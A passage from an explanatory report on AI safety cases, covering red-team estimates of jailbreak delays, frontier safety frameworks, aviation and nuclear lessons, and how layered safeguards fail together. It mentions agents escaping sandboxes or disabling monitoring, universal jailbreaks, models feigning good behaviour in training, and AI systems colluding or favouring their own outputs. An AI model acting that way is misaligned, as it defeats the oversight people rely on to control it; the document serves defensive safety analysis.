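Some invented figures, separate from those for H1 and H2, illustrate the effect. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and can use three a day, which takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant. The novice has no chance of success before then and a 5% chance afterwards. If half of all novices keep trying for 30 days, the average attempt has a 2.5% chance of success.

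Now the red team finds that the safeguards add 60 days. Only one novice in ten lasts 90 days, so the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.5%. Suppose it would be 0.2% with no assistant. At 20 attempts a year, there would be 0.5 successful attacks a year with the unguarded assistant, 0.1 with the guarded one and 0.04 with none. The uplift is the difference between the last two, 0.06 successful attacks a year, multiplied by the damage each would do.

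### Which inputs are measured?

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured by a second red team, then adjusted by experts for illegal methods that the team can't try |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Judged by experts, using the results of capability tests |
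| Requests a novice makes per day | Judged by experts, using the results of capability tests |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Judged by experts |
| Attempts per year | Judged by experts |
| How long novices persist | Judged by experts |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Judged by experts |

Experts also judge whether the list of harmful requests is representative. So the estimates about attackers come from a survey of specialists, even though the safeguards themselves are measured carefully. If the experts underestimate the number of attempts per year by a factor of ten, the estimated uplift will also be ten times too low, however good the red team was.

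Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose cautious values. If the values are too cautious, the model will keep raising false alarms.

The model's assumption that the number of attempts is fixed seems hard to fix that way. The model lets the assistant affect risk only by saving novices time, but an assistant that makes a weapon look achievable might also tempt more people to try. The developer could enter a high number of attempts, but the model uses the same number to calculate the risk without an assistant, so subtracting one risk from the other would still understate what the assistant had caused.

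The model is more reliable when a developer uses it to compare two versions of the same safeguards. Suppose a looser classifier would cut the added delay from 60 days to 30, and a quarter of novices would persist for the 60 days an attack would then take in total. Successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 a year. The number of attempts and the damage per attack cancel out, so the developer can conclude, without knowing either, that the risk would be 2.5 times as high. The developer still has to trust the estimate of how long novices persist, and needs all the inputs that were estimated by judgment to decide whether the higher risk is acceptable.

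The method also doesn't show how much each safeguard in a register contributes. The red team attacks refusal training and the classifiers together, so the hours it spends are evidence only for the group as a whole. To find out what the output classifier contributes, the developer would have to repeat the test with the classifier off. The worked example gives each safeguard its own miss rate without addressing this problem.

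### When the estimate rises

A good result before launch may not last, because far more people start looking for jailbreaks once the assistant is public. The developer in the misuse case therefore follows three policies. It doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above a threshold *T*. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to the jailbreaks circulating online. If the estimated risk is heading above *T*, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

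Clymer and colleagues say the one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder, but they show how to check such a figure. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices already partway through an attempt continue at the speed they would have without safeguards. Because an attempt takes weeks or months, the number of successes climbs slowly. In their example, the risk passes the threshold only after three months, so one month is soon enough. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which is optimistic if news of it spreads widely on social media.

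If a jailbreak let someone cause a catastrophe in a few days, a month would be too slow, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. H2 may be one of them, since a software agent can do damage in minutes. Against such threats, the developer has to rely on safeguards that work immediately and test them in advance. In its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI describes a test that runs continuously. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its isolated research systems, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be cut off from. This is the right kind of evidence for the network isolation entry under H2, provided the models are really trying.

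### What developers commit to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains something close to a hazard register. When a model reaches a capability threshold, staff have to identify the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. They name safeguards against each one, and for each safeguard they choose a measure of effectiveness and the level it must reach.

The results go into a Safeguards Report, which lists the safeguards and security controls for each path to severe harm, describes how effective they are, assesses the residual risk and notes any important limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then decides whether to recommend deployment, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

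The required contents include paths to harm, safeguards, evidence and residual risk, but not an owner for each safeguard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers assumptions more clearly. It commits OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

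The mapping runs from harms to safeguards, so it should expose a path to harm that has no safeguard, but it could easily miss a safeguard that has no recorded purpose. It also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next with little new testing, so some of the evidence in a report may come from an older model. But the framework calls for a reassessment when a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, means the existing report no longer reasonably applies.

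The framework also covers cases where one hazard can weaken the safeguards against another, which separate rows in a register may not show. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods on its own might get around sandboxes or monitoring, which could weaken OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. In the worked example, an agent that disabled the monitoring system would mainly be an H2 problem, but it would also remove a safeguard from H1. A register needs a way to record these links.

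These requirements may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The training guidelines that OpenAI published the next month are instead grouped by kind of safeguard: alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This grouping helps the engineers who build each kind, but it makes a hazard with no safeguard harder to notice.

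Written commitments across the industry are less thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

One criterion is a link between two thresholds, one for a risk indicator (a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is) and one for a control indicator (a measure of how well the safeguards work). When the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards have to meet the second. For instance, a company might commit that once a model can help novices with a weapon, its output classifier must miss no more than 5% of dangerous replies. The company should also be able to use a risk model to explain why 5% is low enough.

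Stelling and colleagues assess these linked thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, one of four dimensions, on which the median company scored 17%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion would have scored only 39%, a lower maximum than in the other three dimensions. Across all criteria, scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

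Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This undermines the linked thresholds, because without a stated tolerance nobody can say whether the classifier may miss 5% of dangerous replies or only 0.5%.

The evaluation covers only what companies have published, so a company with good internal records and a vague public document would score badly. It mostly checks whether a commitment is present, rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the evaluation. The low scores on linked thresholds are still plausible, but they are stronger evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of what its engineers do.

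### The Nimrod register

A company can have a hazard register and still fail to control its hazards. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

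According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The review blamed a general malaise, in which the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

The work also came very late. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* says that the safety case dated from 2001 to 2005, cost £400,000 and was retrospective, meaning that the aircraft was already in service. In November 2004, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call". In a working register, the owner responds to an incident like that by checking whether the assumptions in the affected rows still hold.

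Filling in the status column would not have been enough, because the review also found that the safety case missed the key dangers and was full of errors. An inquiry into one crash also can't show how often other aircraft flew safely with registers just as bad. But the failings themselves are not in much doubt. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

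UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. It rejected one to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have discouraged people from starting with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. An AI company could guard against the same habit by forbidding the release of a model while any hazard in its register is open or unclassified, unless the risk owner has signed for that hazard by name.

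## How are safeguards ranked by importance?

An AI company can't test every safeguard in its hazard register equally hard, so its staff need to decide which ones matter most. Engineers who "classify" safeguards may be sorting them by type (what each one does), grading them by strength (how reliable each one has to be), or ranking them by safety significance (how much of the total risk depends on each one). A strong safeguard can have little significance, like a bank-grade padlock on a shed that contains only a rake.

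### Type: what the safeguard does

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, ranks safeguards in order of precedence. Engineers start at the top and move down when a step isn't feasible. The AI examples in this table are approximate matches.

| Step | In a kitchen with hot oil | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | Bake the potatoes | Filter dangerous biology out of the training data |
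| Reduce the risk by changing the design | Fry in a deep, heavy pan | Refusal training |
| Add an engineered device | Fit a rail around the hob | Output classifier, network isolation |
| Provide a warning | Install a smoke alarm | Monitoring that alerts staff |
| Use procedures, training and protective equipment | Keep children out while frying | Rules for vetting accounts |

AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, says this order runs from most to least effective. Eliminating hot oil removes the risk of oil burns, while a smoke alarm helps only if the battery works and somebody is at home. Under the standard, engineers should not rely on procedures and training alone for the most severe hazards.

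The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts AI safeguards into five groups without ranking them. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it works on its own. Detection and intervention covers classifiers and monitors. Access control covers both identity checks and sandboxes, so it mixes a procedure with an engineered device. Ecosystem support helps outsiders, for example by warning governments about new threats. OpenAI sorts its safeguards against malicious users by the claim each one supports: that users can't get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch those who do, or that the people with access won't misuse it.

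The military order only partly fits AI. Data filtering ranks near the top, but the Forum warns developers not to use it by itself. Much of the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen also helps someone make a vaccine, a model can piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources, and a user can put the missing knowledge back by pasting it into a prompt. "Unlearning", another way to limit capability, tries to remove knowledge after training, but a small amount of further training may reverse it. The Forum reports that developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment than on experimental methods like unlearning, because they can implement and assess the later safeguards more reliably. An AI developer can still use the order to decide what to try first, but has to measure each safeguard to know how far to trust it.

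### Strength: how reliable the safeguard must be

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades the strength of safeguards in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a device that has to act no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the device fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
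| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The hazard determines the safeguard's level. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without a shut-off valve, and the owner will tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. The valve has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. A higher level also requires more careful design, documentation and testing, because calculating how often parts wear out doesn't account for software bugs.

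In the worked example, the output classifier misses 5% of the attempts that reach it and network isolation misses 2%. Both fall within SIL 1, the lowest level. Refusal training (20%), monitoring (30%) and account vetting (50%) fail too often for any level. The comparison is loose because the company's safeguards face many attempts a year, and for busier systems the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead. The safeguards also face opponents who search for weaknesses, unlike a valve that stops overflows.

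### The Boeing 737 MAX

If engineers underestimate a hazard, they set too low a standard for the safeguards against it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Before each crash, MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly.

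Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, found in its final report (2019) that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Aviation rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Because of the lower class, Boeing did not have to do a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree analysis, either of which could have shown the effects of one bad sensor. The committee concluded that if Boeing had assigned a more severe class, it should have avoided relying on a single sensor.

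Boeing chose the lower class because it expected pilots to counter the movement with the ordinary controls. In effect, it counted the pilots as a safeguard with a very low miss rate. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this expectation in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In a real failure, the same sensor also set off several other alerts, which divided the crew's attention.

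Earlier evidence had suggested that pilots might not react in time. According to the US House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended activation and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Before the aircraft returned to service, the Federal Aviation Administration required new software that compares readings from two sensors.

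An AI company could mistakenly class a hazard as minor because it expects monitoring to catch it. The classification would then hide an assumption that the monitoring works, and people might not think to test that assumption. To avoid this, analysts can first estimate how bad the hazard would be without any safeguards, then account for each safeguard separately.

### AI tiers grade the model

AI developers have tiers too, but they describe the model's ability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording that three companies use. These are the tiers for biological and chemical weapons at OpenAI and Anthropic, in simplified form:

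| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Help people with basic technical training create known threats |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic "CB-1" | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
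| Anthropic "CB-2" | Significantly help attackers, such as expert teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond COVID-19 |

Google DeepMind has a single tier for these weapons, which roughly matches High and CB-1.

None of these tiers sets a maximum failure probability. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model to meet a "High standard", but they meet it if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets its own thresholds for that. A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous replies and one that misses 20% could both be used to protect a High model. For the Critical tier, the 2025 framework required staff to halt further development until OpenAI had specified the standard.

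The tiers resemble aviation's hazard classes without the numbers, and they apply unevenly across companies. Anterola and colleagues compare two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered no requirement, though Anthropic could still add safeguards voluntarily. As a shared minimum, the researchers propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes the attack even once under fixed test conditions.

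### Expected harm and how the model is released

Anterola and colleagues also try to connect a model's ability to the strength its safeguards need. For each type of attack, they estimate

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the damage from a success. They add up the extra harm that AI causes across ten types of cyberattack, then multiply by an "exposure" factor for how the developer releases the model. An ordinary public API, a connection through which any customer's software can use the model, has a factor of 1.

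For example, they assume 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks a year on large companies before AI. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. Each attempt has a 60% chance of success, a figure they take from the simulated network. Each successful attack costs $4 million, so the 3,000 extra successful attacks cause $12 billion in damage.

Across all ten types, the results are:

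| Release condition | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year and conclude that only internal use is clearly acceptable. An API for vetted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirm that the vetting, monitoring and other safeguards work well enough. To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, those safeguards have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. Treated as a miss rate for the whole set of safeguards, that percentage falls in the SIL 1 range, so the target isn't extreme by industrial standards, though it may still be hard to meet against determined attackers.

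The figure for vetted customers is mostly a guess. It depends on exposure factors, from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most capable states, which Anterola and colleagues say they chose rather than measured. They assume that existing attackers become no more successful. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attacks from the assumed 50% to 60%, the extra damage from ransomware would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. But the estimate leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

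The verdict against public APIs has a different problem, because the test behind it hardly distinguishes the models that worry people from those that don't. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm a year through a public API, about 50 times the reference level, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes. The reference level also comes from a Californian law about single incidents, while the estimates add up a whole year of mostly small ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main contribution is to link a tolerated level of harm to a required level of protection, which the companies' own tiers don't do.

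### Significance: how much risk depends on the safeguard

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. Its *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced a detailed system for ranking their equipment by significance. Until then, plants had given "special treatment", such as extra testing and paperwork, to all equipment labelled "safety-related", meaning equipment needed in the accidents the plant's designers planned for. Some of that equipment matters little, while some equipment without the label matters a great deal.

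The rule, 10 CFR 50.69, is optional for plant owners. The current text, in the eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the government's online edition, has four classes:

| | Significant for safety | Low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

RISC-2 is for equipment that matters for safety although nobody had labelled it safety-related. An AI company's equivalent might be an hourly request limit that the billing team introduced to control costs but that also slows down attackers. RISC-3 is for equipment that is labelled safety-related but matters little. An AI example might be a classifier with excellent documentation that hardly affects the risk.

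Plant owners have to monitor RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment and check that it performs as well as their analysis assumes. They can drop some special treatment for RISC-3 equipment, but still have to inspect and test it. A panel of experts in risk assessment, plant operation and engineering assigns the classes. The panel must consider defence in depth and safety margins as well as calculated risk. It must also classify whole systems, so that an owner can't pick only the parts that are convenient to downgrade.

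The rule sets no numerical cut-offs. Those come from a 2005 guideline by NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, and NRC staff accepted the method. It uses two measures:

- Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk with a safeguard completely failed, divided by the present risk.
- Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of the present risk that would disappear if the safeguard never failed.

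In symbols, if *R* is the present risk,

$$\text{RAW} = \frac{R_{\text{always fails}}}{R} \qquad \text{F-V} = \frac{R - R_{\text{never fails}}}{R}$$

The company in the worked example expects 0.27 events a year: 0.15 cases of serious help with a weapon and 0.12 of an agent exceeding its scope. Suppose account vetting stops working. Twice as many people now reach the other safeguards, so the weapons figure doubles to 0.30 and the total rises to 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.27 gives a RAW of about 1.6. If vetting never failed, the weapons events would disappear, taking 0.15 of the 0.27 with them, so its F-V is 0.56. The same calculation for each safeguard gives:

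| Safeguard | Events per year if it always fails | RAW | Events per year if it never fails | F-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 6.15 | 22.8 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Output classifier | 3.12 | 11.6 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Activity monitoring | 0.90 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refusal training | 0.87 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Account vetting | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

### Why the measures disagree about vetting

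NEI's cut-offs are a RAW above 2 or an F-V above 0.005. Vetting falls short of the first but exceeds the second more than a hundredfold. For safeguards that work one after another, as in this example, the two measures have a simple relationship, where *m* is the safeguard's miss rate:

$$\text{RAW} = 1 + \text{F-V} \times \left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right)$$

Vetting and the classifier have the same F-V because they guard against the same attempts. But the classifier misses only 5% of them, so its failure would add a lot of risk. Vetting already misses half, so its complete failure would add less, which is why its RAW is low. Its high F-V means the company would gain a lot by improving it.

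Halving vetting's miss rate would cut the total from 0.27 to 0.195 events a year, while halving the miss rate of isolation, the safeguard with the highest RAW, would cut it only to 0.21. Vetting may also be easier to improve, since it fails so often. The company should therefore take most care to keep isolation working, but might reduce the total more by spending any extra money on vetting.

Under the NEI method, a component that exceeds any one cut-off becomes a candidate for the significant classes, so vetting qualifies. The measures disagree in a similar way for a valve in NEI's own example, which has a RAW of 1.7 and an F-V of about 0.011. If a component falls below every cut-off, analysts still have to check whether the result changes under different assumptions, such as much higher rates of human error, and the expert panel still reviews it.

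A separate cut-off, a RAW of 20, applies to several components failing together from one cause. If one jailbreak disabled both refusal training and the classifier, the company would expect 15.12 events a year, which is a RAW of 56. The RAW of each safeguard alone doesn't measure the effect of losing both.

### How far to trust the ranking

NEI chose its cut-offs for nuclear plants, which have thousands of components that each affect a small part of the risk. An F-V of 0.005 is a useful dividing line there, but when there are only five safeguards and two hazards, all five safeguards easily exceed it, so it can't separate the important ones from the unimportant ones.

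The ranking also depends on how the company weighs different harms. All events count equally in the table above. If the company instead counts each weapons event as 100 times worse than an agent exceeding its scope, the classifier's RAW rises to 19.8, while isolation's drops from 22.8 to 1.4, moving it from the top of the list to the bottom. Readers can therefore learn very little from a ranking published without its weights.

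Both measures are relative, so they can also hide changes in absolute risk. If a new jailbreak raised the classifier's miss rate to 50%, and every event again counted equally, isolation's RAW would fall to 4.6. Isolation would still prevent 5.88 events a year, but it would look less important only because the classifier had got worse. Listing the number of events each safeguard prevents alongside its RAW avoids this misunderstanding.

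Ranking safeguards this way requires a reasonable estimate of the risk. Nuclear plants use a probabilistic risk assessment, a detailed model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident, and outside experts have to review it. NEI notes that its process generally puts more equipment in the significant classes when there is no such analysis. AI companies know far less about their hazards, so by the same logic they should treat most safeguards as significant until they have evidence to the contrary.

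The NRC is considering wider use of this approach. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would offer a voluntary alternative to the present quality-assurance requirements, in which the requirements for each item would depend on how much it contributes to safety and risk.

### Do AI developers publish such a ranking?

No AI developer appears to publish a ranking of its safeguards by importance. OpenAI doesn't require its Safeguards Reports to include an estimate of how much the risk would rise if a particular safeguard failed. The capability tiers don't provide this estimate either, because they don't depend on which safeguards surround the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers test safeguards both individually and together, so some developers may have the data for an internal ranking.

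A developer can rank the safeguards for a single hazard by repeating the red-team test with each safeguard switched off in turn. Dividing the attack success rate in each of these tests by the rate with all safeguards on gives that safeguard's RAW for the attacks in the test. The developer needs estimates of attack frequency and severity only to compare safeguards across hazards. Running the tests in a closed environment would avoid exposing the public while a safeguard is off.

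## How much protection do several safeguards give together?

In the worked example, the company multiplied the miss rates of its safeguards to estimate how many attempts would get past all of them. This is the product rule, and it holds if the safeguards fail independently:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the combined protection depends on safeguards failing independently. A single safeguard that misses 1% of events lets through one in a hundred. Ten safeguards that each miss 10%, and fail independently, together let through one in ten billion. But if all ten always fail on the same occasions, they let through one in ten, which is worse than the single safeguard.

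Without independence, the company can still multiply, but it needs different numbers:

$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \times m_{2|1} \times m_{3|1,2} \times \dots$$

Here $m_{2|1}$ is the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses, and $m_{3|1,2}$ is the share of the misses common to both that the third also misses. Testing the second safeguard by itself gives $m_2$, which can be very different from $m_{2|1}$.

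### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use the product rule in a method called layer of protection analysis. They multiply the yearly frequency of an event that could start an accident by the miss rate of each layer of protection, then compare the result with the frequency they are willing to tolerate.

The chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without safeguards, and its owner will tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. Suppose it has an alarm that prompts an operator to stop the flow, which fails one time in 10, and an automatic shut-off valve, which fails one time in 50. The expected frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 overflows a year, or one every 5,000 years, which just meets the owner's target.

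A layer must meet four conditions before an analyst may count it. It must be specific, meaning its designers intended it to stop this particular event. It must be independent of the other layers and of the event's cause. It must be dependable, which usually means it stops at least nine events in ten. And it must be auditable, so that an inspector can confirm from tests and records that it still works. A layer that fails any of these conditions can stay in place, but it gets no credit, meaning the safety case attributes no risk reduction to it.

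Independence is probably the easiest test for the tank's owner to fail without noticing. If the alarm and the valve both rely on one gauge, and the gauge sticks one time in 100, the gauge alone will cause an overflow about once every 1,000 years. That is five times the tolerated rate, even if the alarm and the valve each have exactly the miss rate the owner measured.

The AI company would struggle to meet these tests. For H1, serious help with a weapon, only the output classifier is dependable enough, because the other three safeguards each miss more than one attempt in ten. A strict analyst would therefore multiply 100 attempts by the classifier's 5% and get 5 events a year instead of 0.15. This seems too harsh, because the tenfold minimum suits a quick method that works in rough orders of magnitude, and a red team can measure a miss rate of 50%. The company has less reason to relax the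 independence test, since its engineers may have trained the model and the classifier on the same jailbreaks.

### What shared causes do

When several safeguards fail together for one shared reason, like the stuck gauge, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Suppose two similar safeguards each have a miss rate *p*, and a fraction *β* of those misses comes from a cause that defeats both. The remaining misses are independent. The chance that both safeguards miss is then

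$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-\beta)^2 p^2 + \beta p$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.1, the independent part is about 0.0020 and the shared part is 0.0050, for a total of 0.0070. The product rule gives 0.0025. The pair therefore fails nearly three times as often as the product rule predicts, even though only a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate only from 0.0070 to 0.0051. Further copies cannot bring it below 0.0050, because the shared cause makes them all fail. The company would do slightly better to keep two safeguards and halve *β*, perhaps by training them on different data, which would lower the rate to 0.0048.

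Safeguards can also fail together without any shared part, simply because some attempts are harder to stop than others. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model of this effect by the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that write and check code. The same algebra works for two safeguards. If $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ are the chances that each one misses a particular attempt *x*, then across all attempts

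$$P(\text{both miss}) = \overline{m_1}\,\overline{m_2} + \text{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The second term is the covariance, which is positive if the attempts that are hard for one safeguard to catch tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 90% of attempts are crude and 10% are skilful, and each safeguard misses 1% of the crude attempts and 41% of the skilful ones. Each safeguard then misses 5% of attempts overall, so the product rule again gives 0.0025. The true figure is 0.0169, almost seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the skilful attempts. A test that consisted mostly of crude attempts would give the company little warning of this.

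### The worked example with correlated failures

Suppose the company's classifier misses 40% of the attempts that get past refusal training. Ten attempts a year still reach the classifier, but 4 get past it instead of 0.5. Monitoring fails to stop 30% of those, so H1 rises from 0.15 events a year (about one every seven years) to 1.2. If H2 stays the same and events are independent, the chance of at least one event of either kind in a year rises from about 24% to 73%.

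The classifier's 5% miss rate may be correct only for typical dangerous replies, if the engineers measured it on a standard collection of them. Refusal training prevents some dangerous replies, and the ones that still get through may be much harder for the classifier to recognise.

Overlap between the two safeguards can't explain the whole increase. If a 5% miss rate applied to all 50 attempts that get through vetting, the classifier would miss 2.5 of them with refusal training switched off. Even if all of those were among the 10 that refusal training misses, H1 would reach only 0.75 events a year. For H1 to reach 1.2, the test must also have been too easy.

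Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring this kind of dependence. The original version divides a checker's miss rate on one particular builder's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. For the two safeguards, the ratio is 40% divided by 5%, or 8. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the second safeguard is especially good where the first is weak. Designers can sometimes achieve a ratio below 1 by deliberately making the two safeguards different.

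The company could detect a ratio of 8 with a small study. It could collect 20 dangerous replies that got past refusal training and run the classifier on them. The classifier should miss about one of the 20 if its miss rate is 5%, and about eight if it is 40%. The replies need to come from a range of attackers and methods, since 20 versions of the same trick would amount to one test.

### Evidence from programs and language models

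In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Software engineers had hoped they would, so that several versions could vote on each answer. According to Ghanem, the 27 programs in the test failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem.

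The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that systems built by separate teams fail independently. An AI company can't use it to estimate how strongly the failures of a classifier and a sandbox are correlated, because the 27 programs all did the same job, while a classifier and a sandbox do different jobs.

Language models are a closer comparison. Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of human programmers, and Ghanem reports that both found substantial common failure. In other work that Ghanem cites, Goel and colleagues found that, after allowing for chance, models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Panickssery and colleagues found that models asked to judge text recognise and favour their own. These results are a problem for any developer who uses one language model to supervise another, particularly if the two come from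 the same family.

Buying the supervising model from a different vendor helps only partly, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem lists other things two systems may share, including an ancestor model, safety training, the surrounding software and the specification they check their work against. Mathematical proofs and conventional programs that apply fixed rules are more promising sources of independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem's broadest claim, labelled a hypothesis, is that AI systems with a shared origin will fail together when they build, defend and test the same software. Nobody has measured this across all three roles.

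*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) also found correlated failures in stacks of AI safeguards. In a test without attackers who adapt, two language-model judges together missed 5.2% of the agent actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, they would have missed 1.1%. The beta-factor formula gives the measured result when *β* is about 0.46. Engineers often assume 0.1 or less for ordinary hardware, so a safety case for AI shouldn't simply borrow their figure.

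### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai ask a related question about alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. They considered seven conditions that might cause a technique to fail, and judged which of seven techniques each condition threatens. The table shows their judgments for four of the techniques.

In AI feedback, a model instead of a person rates another model's answers, using written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.

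| Condition that might cause failure | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model starts feigning good behaviour early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
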